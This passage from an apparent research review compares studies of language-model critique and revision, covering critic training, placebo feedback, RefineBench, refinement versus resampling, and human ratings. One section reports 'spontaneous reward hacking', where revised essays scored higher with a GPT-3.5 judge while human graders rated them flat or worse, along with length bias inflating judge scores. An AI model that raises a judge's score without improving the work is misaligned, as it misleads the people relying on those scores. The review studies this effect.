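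The result also shows that comparing revised answers with the draft can overstate the critique's effect. About a third of the 2.78-point gain could be achieved without any critique, as could about two thirds of the 1.49-point gain measured with the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic.

The trained critic's advantage did not come from size, since it started as a copy of the reviser. The result supports training a critic for its reviser, but it doesn't show that a model gains anything from ordinary self-critique, because Kim and colleagues did not include an untrained Qwen3-8B critic in this comparison.

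### Larger gains from a very small critic

Yang and colleagues found much larger gains with a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters. They varied the size of either the drafting model or the reviser, kept the other at 32 billion parameters, and averaged the differences between using the critic's critiques and a no-critique control.

| Task | What the score measures | Gain, drafting model varied | Gain, reviser varied |
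|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | Plans that meet every constraint (%) | +9.67 | +10.34 |
| Summarising news | Key sentences covered (%) | +4.56 | +5.21 |
| Logic puzzles | Cells filled in correctly (%) | +7.97 | +7.86 |
| Speeding up programs | Programs both correct and faster (%) | +9.03 | +11.06 |
| Filling a gap in a story | GPT-4's rating of the fit | +3.71 | +4.01 |

It is surprising that such a small model helps this much, especially since about a third of its critiques of logic puzzles were misleading. The tasks partly explain this. A meeting that is 15 minutes too short is a clear fault with an obvious fix, and a failed plan becomes a successful one once the last such fault is fixed. Fixing a single fault in a WritingBench story rarely changes the score so much.

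The critique may also help by giving the system more tokens to work with. Each model could write at most 700 tokens, so a reviser without a critique had to find the draft's faults and write the new answer within that limit. A critic had another 700 tokens to examine the draft first. Yang and colleagues did not test a generic or mismatched critique, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the critique being correct.

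Some of the gain over the control may also come from critiques that only limited the damage done by revising. Weak revisers often made drafts worse even with good critiques, and they may have done more harm without them. In those cases, the critique would count as a gain even though the user would have been better off with the original draft.

### A placebo test with small code models

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) compared error feedback with a placebo. When a program fails its tests, the usual practice is to show the model the failed program with information about the error and ask for a repair. The placebo prompt had the same task and layout but a block of empty text in place of the error information. The comparison used 40 programming tasks that were hard for models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Each method had four attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt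 passed the visible tests.

The models solved 10 tasks with the error information and 12 with the placebo. İşcan then tried training instead of prompting, using 1,964 examples that paired tasks and failed programs with their real errors. The trained model solved 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained model. A model trained on the same examples with the errors shuffled between tasks solved 10.

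These results contain no sign that the error information helped, but they don't show that it was useless. İşcan did not test whether the methods were equivalent. The plan, fixed in advance, required the error information to beat the placebo by at least five of the 40 tasks, or 12.5 percentage points. A 10-point advantage, like the one Yang and colleagues found in planning meetings, would not have met that requirement.

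The experiment is most useful as a guide to making fair comparisons. İşcan's first placebo prompt left out the programming task, which would have made almost any real feedback look good. A pilot run exposed the mistake. İşcan also withdrew a claim that a method for allocating attempts gained 6 points, because the gain disappeared when the competing methods had the same number of attempts.

Model size seemed to matter more than the feedback. In the project's records, the share of tasks that at least one method solved rose from 27.5% with a model of 0.5 billion parameters to 60% with one of 1.5 billion. İşcan presents this as a description, not a test.

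### When the critic already knows the fault

The opposite extreme is a critic that knows exactly what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, created this situation by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. One error changed a command to delete inactive users into one that deletes all users.

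The same model then wrote feedback as a user might, at three strengths. The weakest only said the answer was wrong, the next pointed out the problem, and the strongest explained how to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took 1,000 examples of real feedback from chatbot conversations, after filtering out requests that reflected only one user's preferences. A reviser then tried to improve each answer with and without the feedback, and a judge decided whether each revision had fixed the fault.

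| Reviser and type of fault | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26 | 53 |

Feedback helped in every row. The stronger reviser found most of the planted errors on its own, so feedback could add little. Qwen3-8B missed more than half of them on its own but could repair many with feedback.

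The test with planted errors favours feedback because the critic planted the error and so knows what it is, and few critics have that advantage. The measure also favours feedback, because the judge checks only the fault that the feedback concerns. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, since human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge on them (0.24 out of a possible 1) but closely on planted errors (0.81).

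Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which of the two revisions was better overall. For Gemini 3 Flash's repairs of planted errors, the judge preferred the revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%. The rest were ties. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time for planted errors and 34% for real conversations. With Qwen3-8B as the reviser, those figures were 80.9% and 54%.

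An overall score can hide a real benefit from critique. If a judge doesn't notice that a command in one answer deletes every user, it will choose between the two answers on style. Gains measured by a judge, such as those on WritingBench, may understate the benefit when the critique identifies a subtle factual error. A study that checks only whether the fault was repaired can overstate the benefit by missing harm to the rest of the answer.

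### Revising alone and revising with a checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, to test how well models revise their answers with and without feedback. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. A model writes a first answer and can revise it over four more turns. It either revises alone and decides when to stop, or receives feedback on the requirements it has not yet met.

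| Model | First answer (%) | Fifth turn, alone (%) | Fifth turn, with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Revising without feedback barely changed the scores, while revising with feedback multiplied them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may revise better without feedback. The gap also overstates the value of ordinary critique, because the feedback came from the grading checklist. A good answer can fail because it leaves out a point that the checklist happens to require.

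Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without marking which items their answers had failed. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 48.2%. Each model improved about 70% as much as it did with full feedback, so the models could find many of their own omissions once they knew what the answer should contain. When feedback covered only half of the checklist, models corrected the items in that half but still struggled with the others.

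Revision can also make answers worse. Lee and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-R1's changes, apparently by checklist item. Between the first and second turns, 1.4% of items went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. Between the second and third, the figures were 8.1% and 19.1%. The model also used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens for revising than for its first answer.

Huang and colleagues used RefineBench to test whether GOLF makes a model better at revising. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

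| Training | Revising alone (%) | Revising with the checklist (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.79 | 31.75 | 17.96 |
| GRPO | 24.25 | 42.80 | 18.55 |
| GOLF | 28.41 | 57.07 | 28.66 |

GRPO raised both scores by about the same amount, so the model gained no more from the checklist than before. GOLF raised the score with the checklist much more, which suggests that the model learned to use critiques by practicing with them. These scores can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that the same untrained model passed only 1.0% of the time when it revised alone. The two teams probably used different questions or scoring rules.

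### Critique applied to eight attempts

None of these experiments compares revision with sampling more answers. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their system samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem and revises each in four rounds. In every round, the same model continues or rewrites the solution, then criticises and corrects it. The final answer is the most common one among the eight. They also ran a version without the critique step.

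The table gives the average over five tests. The number of model calls per problem follows from the steps of each method.

| Method | Calls | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no revision | 8 | 39.0 | 13.2 |
| Revision without critiques, then vote | 72 | 42.7 | 21.9 |
| Revision with critiques, then vote | 104 | 44.6 | 25.7 |

Rewriting without a critique produced between two thirds and 70% of the improvement. For the smaller model, much of this gain came from one test, MATH-500, where rewriting alone raised the score from 29.4% to 55.6%. A jump that large may mean many first attempts had a simple defect, such as an unfinished solution or an answer in the wrong format.

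Critiques added another 1.9 points for the larger model and 3.8 for the smaller one. They never lowered a score, but several of the gains represent very few extra correct answers. On the 40-problem AMC test, the larger model got one more problem right and the smaller got two more. The critiques also took 32 extra calls per problem, and Bilal and colleagues did not test whether 104 plain samples would do as well. They give one reason to doubt it, which is that 32 samples on AIME 2024 contained only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning on average, compared with 1.2 for two samples.

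They also measured how often the correction step turned wrong answers right and right answers wrong, but they show these rates only in graphs. For some models and rounds, corrections spoiled more answers than they fixed. The final score can still rise, because in a vote among eight solutions the others can outvote an isolated mistake. A system that revised a single answer would not have this protection.

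The final answer also doesn't always show how a critique affected the reasoning. Bilal and colleagues print one revision in full as an example of success. In the problem, a triangle has two equal sides, AB and BC, and the answer is 28°. In the first round, the model reached 28° with a mostly sound argument. In the second, it wrote a faulty argument, and the critique's objection to it used an equation that would make the angle −34°. The correction did not use that equation, but it treated the wrong pair of angles as equal. Every version still ended in 28°, so the scoring program would count all of them as correct.

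### Where a critique adds most

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used the critique differently. In the two studies with tiny models, for example, Yang and colleagues had the tiny model write the critiques and usually had a larger model apply them, while İşcan's small models had to make the repairs themselves. A weak critic is less of a problem than a weak reviser, because a model may be able to notice that a meeting is too short without being able to rebuild the schedule.

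A critique seems to help most when the reviser can repair a fault but cannot find it. Qwen3-8B could repair the planted errors but not find them. Gemini 3 Flash could usually do both, so it gained less. On RefineBench, even the strongest models could not find the faults they were able to repair, because they could not know what the checklist required. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often failed even when given the requirements.

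The task affects both how much a plain second draft helps and how useful a critique is. In open-ended writing, almost any competent rewrite can improve the style, so the no-critique control does fairly well and a critique must supply something specific to beat it. In mathematics, a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot diagnose its failed solution either, which limits self-critique. Planning tasks suit critique because a model can check each constraint separately. Unaided revision generally fails in RefineBench, but law questions are one partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on them and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, perhaps because rereading a long legal problem brings up issues that the first answer missed.

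The largest differences in gains probably come from differences in what the critic knows. Feedback helped far more when the critic had the grading checklist, or knew of a planted error, than when a model criticised its own mathematics. Training matters too, as Kim and colleagues showed with their critic. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing separate experiments, because no study has varied the task, the critic's knowledge and the reviser's strength together.

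### From one answer to a group

In all these experiments, each revision starts from a single answer. Even Bilal and colleagues' system combines its eight solutions only in the final vote. A reviser that sees a whole group has more information before it reads any critique. If four candidates recommend a train and one recommends a taxi, the disagreement alone gives the reviser something to check. The no-critique control should therefore be harder to beat when the reviser sees a group than when it sees one draft.

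This advantage mostly disappears when every candidate has failed, which is when GOLF uses its revisions. Critique can still help when the reviser also sees other attempts. In Huang and colleagues' preliminary study of failed mathematics problems, adding critique to the other attempts raised the share of correct revisions by almost 11 percentage points, though the critic was a much larger model than the reviser.

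Huang and colleagues did not test generic or mismatched critiques. One useful test would be to give the reviser a group of critiques written for another prompt, which would show whether it benefits merely from having more text that looks like feedback. Irrelevant advice might do more harm here than it did on WritingBench, because eight useless critiques take up much more of the reviser's prompt than one.

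Another way to test whether the critiques matter is to swap them between candidates for the same prompt. The warning about the last train would still be useful below the taxi answer, but "shorten the directions" would make no sense below an answer that has none. If swapping made no difference, the reviser would be using the critiques as general advice, and a developer could replace them with one list of common faults. If the revisions got worse, it would matter which critique belongs to which candidate, and a summary that drops the candidate numbers would lose useful information.

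## Whether people find the revised answers better

For mathematics and code, an answer key or a test run can show whether a revision is better. For essays, advice and reports, most of the gains described so far are in scores from a language-model judge, which may not match what readers prefer. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers with a summary at the top and a confident tone. Critiques from a similar model will tend to recommend both, and the reviser will add them. The score will then rise even if readers learn nothing more. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving at the task it is supposed to measure.

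### Essays that improved mainly for their judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this risk in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, writing feedback and scoring conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. Another copy rewrote the essay using the feedback and scores, and the two repeated this five times. The researchers also varied whether each copy could see one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 chains of revisions each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

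Pan and colleagues then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Each essay had three graders, who used the same scoring guide as the judge, and nobody graded two essays from the same chain.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the human ones, and they stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. The paper shows these scores only in graphs. The human graders agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, details and style either levelled off after the first revision or dropped in the last few.

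A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human ones when it graded one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback, so poor grading ability alone does not explain the original judge's scores. The gap between the original judge and the human graders also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer were given different numbers of earlier rounds. A developer can easily apply this by having a judge that has not been given the drafts or critiques score the final answer.

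GPT-4's judge also gave higher scores than people did, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so these results don't show how large the problem is today. The same cause could still affect newer systems, especially in training, where a model may learn to produce what one judge scores highly over thousands of prompts.

### What GOLF's scores can show

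GOLF's results on open-ended prompts come entirely from language-model judges. Huang and colleagues used a Qwen3 model as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the final tests, so a trick that works only on the Qwen3 judge would not help in those tests. However, GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers given to the critic during training, so the critiques may have steered the model towards answers that GPT-4o rates highly. Such steering can't fully explain GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO, whose rewards came from comparisons with the same kind of reference answer.

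The 9.27-point lead on Llama breaks down as follows:

| Score | Critique-GRPO | GOLF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 47.45 | 53.42 | +5.97 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 43.31 | 69.67 | +26.36 |
| WildBench | 25.09 | 34.42 | +9.33 |
| Arena-Hard 1 | 50.15 | 52.40 | +2.25 |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 13.73 | 25.03 | +11.30 |
| Creative writing | 65.76 | 66.21 | +0.45 |

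GOLF is ahead on every score, but the two methods are nearly level in creative writing. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score contributes 47% of the total difference. Without it, GOLF's average lead is about 5.9 points.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, each with a reference answer, and the judge chooses between that answer and the model's. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. The correction for length uses a statistical model to estimate how much the difference in length affected the judge's choices, then predicts the win rate if both answers were equally long. A model that wins 60% of comparisons, mostly with much longer answers, might have a corrected rate of 45%.

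With Llama, the correction raised GOLF's win rate by 16.3 points and lowered those of the other four trained models by 2.3 to 6.1 points. GOLF's increase could be explained if its answers were much shorter than the reference answers and often won anyway, which would benefit readers. But Huang and colleagues do not report answer lengths, and with Qwen the correction changed GOLF's win rate by only 0.1 points.

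The 69.67 calls for caution for another reason. Huang and colleagues write that GOLF finished 12.7% above Pairwise-GRPO on AlpacaEval 2, which would put its corrected score at about 48.7, but the score in their table is 61% above Pairwise-GRPO's. The two figures may come from different points in training.

Length matters particularly for merged critiques, because eight critiques can contain eight different suggestions for additions. Huang and colleagues instruct their training judge to avoid length bias and let it suggest removals, but they don't test how well these instructions work.

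### A before-and-after test with only model judges

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. (These are not the Yang and colleagues who tested meeting plans.) After the first draft, a planning model sends parts of the survey to a reviewer and a reviser, and repeats this until it accepts the result or reaches a limit.

The researchers tested this stage by having GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models score drafts before and after revision. Average scores rose for critical analysis, coherence, academic rigour and readability. Using several model families makes it less likely that the result reflects one model's biases, but the families may share some biases, such as favouring formal prose.

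A separate experiment compares the full system with a version that skips revision. The overall quality score was 8.34 out of 10 with revision and 7.89 without it, a difference well above the usual variation between runs. MiMo-V2.5, which also wrote the surveys, gave these scores. The share of claims that their cited papers supported was only slightly higher with revision, at 0.630 compared with 0.613, and that difference is within the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that revision "polishes rather than transforms". Given these two results, it may have improved the writing more than the evidence behind it.

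Human experts compared DeepSurvey's finished surveys with human-written ones. They preferred DeepSurvey's in 83.3% of 24 comparisons, but in only half when judging writing quality alone. The experts never saw the drafts from before revision, so their preferences can't show whether revision helped.

When choosing the better of two surveys, the automatic judge agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.65 compared with 0.70, out of a possible 1). It may be less reliable at comparing a draft with its revision, because these usually differ less than two separate surveys do.

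### Readers compare trained models

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence from human judges that training with critiques can help. Three university students, whose primary language was English, compared pairs of answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They chose the better answer or called a tie, and the majority decided the result for each prompt.

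| Comparison | First model preferred | Tie | Second model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the TAISCORE critic vs untrained | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| Trained with the TAISCORE critic vs trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Critic and writer trained in turns vs trained once each | 36 | 8 | 5 |

In the last two comparisons, one prompt had no majority.

These preferences are too lopsided to be due to chance. They agree with the automatic scores about which model is better, but are much stronger than those scores would suggest. The model trained with the TAISCORE critic beat the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by only 0.55 points out of 100 on WritingBench, yet the students preferred it five times as often. A difference that is small on average can still be consistent enough for readers to notice. The students may also have responded to something that counts for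 little in the benchmark, such as length or layout.

The comparison with the untrained model tests the training method as a whole, because no control model was trained on revisions written without critiques. The comparison between critics is more informative, because the two models' training differed only in the source of the critiques. Something about the TAISCORE critic's feedback led to answers that people liked more.

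The models wrote all of these answers without help. The students did not compare drafts with revisions, and each revision used in training came from one critique of one draft. The students' preferences therefore support using critiques in training, but they don't show whether merged feedback improves answers.

### Finance professionals rate merged critiques

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) does pool several people's critiques. Three language models each answered 520 questions about public companies, such as how a company's strategy had changed. For each question, several finance professionals compared the three answers side by side, voted for the best one, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. In total, 411 people wrote 3,853 critiques, about seven per question. The suggestions for improvement were short, averaging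 12 words.

For 419 of the questions, a language model then revised the answers in two ways:

- **Critique-based revision.** The model condensed the comments on each question into themes and used them to revise the answers.
- **Vote-based revision.** The model saw all three answers and which one had won the vote, but no comments. It had to work out for itself what made the winner better.

For the final test, Ling and colleagues chose the 50 questions on which the voters had agreed most. A new group of 100 professionals rated the winning answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. Each person rated the answers to five questions.

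| | Original winner | Critique-based | Vote-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which it had the highest average | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| "No further improvement needed" | 42% | 52% | 41% |

People rated both kinds of revision higher than the original, by 0.46 and 0.42 points, and these gains are statistically significant. The 0.04-point difference between the two revisions is not significant.

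The shares for "no further improvement needed" are only weak evidence in favour of written critiques. Raters answered this question only about the version they had picked as best, so the three percentages come from different sets of ratings. The association between the version and the amount of improvement needed was also not significant (p = 0.550).

Surprisingly, several experts' written comments added little to their votes. This may be because the vote-based reviser received the two losing answers, which could supply ideas and show what to avoid. The two methods also used different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critiques. There was no control without comments or votes, so rewriting alone could account for some or all of the gain over the original.

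Revision helped weak answers most. Some of the lowest-rated originals gained up to four points, while originals rated 9 or 10 lost an average of 2.2. Ling and colleagues suggest revising only answers below some standard of quality. That seems sensible, but the pattern is probably exaggerated. Each average comes from about ten ratings, so some originals scored 9 partly by luck, and their revisions would tend to score lower even if they were just as good.

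The human ratings are better evidence that the revisions looked clear and useful than that they were accurate. The median rater spent 21 minutes on 15 answers, including time to write comments. That is less than a minute and a half per answer, too little to check the figures in a financial brief. Ling and colleagues warn that revision can introduce false statements. Seeing the answers side by side may also have drawn raters' attention to layout, and critique-based revision had changed the tables in 84% to 92% of answers, depending on the original model.

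The professionals' comments show how critique can make answers longer even when readers value brevity. In the pilot survey's 1,042 evaluations, they praised clarity and brevity 30% of the time but asked for a shorter answer only 6% of the time. They asked far more often for better section headers (20%), summaries or tables (18%), or sources (13%). A reviser that follows the most common requests will therefore mostly add to the answer. In one case, vote-based revision cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while critique-based revision kept much of the irrelevant material.

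### Counting the faults directly

To find out whether critiques reduced repetition, vagueness or omissions, a developer can label each sentence and apply measures like those described earlier, because an overall preference doesn't show what changed.

Take the airport example, in which the traveller lands just after the last train has left. Before reading any answers, an assessor lists five things the traveller needs to know: which transport is running, where to find it, how long it takes, what it costs and how to pay. The draft has three sentences:

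> Take a taxi, because the last train leaves at 12:30 a.m. Taxis wait outside Exit B. The ride takes 25 minutes.

Critiques of several candidates ask for the price, the payment methods and a firmer recommendation. The revision has eight sentences, which the assessor labels as follows:

| Sentence in the revision | Label |
|---|---|
| Take a taxi, because the last train leaves at 12:30 a.m. | Covers transport |
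| The train will have stopped running when you land. | Repeats the first sentence |
| Taxis wait outside Exit B. | Covers location |
| The ride takes 25 minutes. | Covers time |
| The fare is about $40. | Covers cost |
| Drivers accept cards. | Covers payment |
| Taxis are a convenient and comfortable choice. | Vague |
| A taxi is therefore your best option. | Repeats the first sentence |

The assessor can now calculate a score for each fault:

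| Measure | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: listed points included | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Uniqueness: distinct points per sentence | 3/3 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Specificity: distinct points with a usable detail | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Density: listed points per sentence | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Coverage rises while the other three scores fall. A judge that looks for completeness would prefer the revision, and the traveller might too, because the fare is useful. But removing the two repetitions and the vague sentence would leave five sentences with full coverage and 1.00 on every other measure. The omissions listed in the critiques were real, but the reviser added padding along with the missing facts.

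Published tests already use some of these measures. Kim and colleagues used a benchmark for research reports, in which a model checks each report against a list of key points. The untrained model covered 71.9% of the points. Training with the TAISCORE critic raised this to 75.2%, and alternating between training the critic and training the writer raised it to 76.1%. The share of points that the reports contradicted fell slightly, from 1.15% to 1.03%.

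The labels depend on judgment, especially for vagueness, so at least two people should label a sample without knowing which text is the revision. Giving revisions with and without critiques the same word limit also helps, because the reviser then has to cut something for each addition, and readers can judge whether the change improved the answer.
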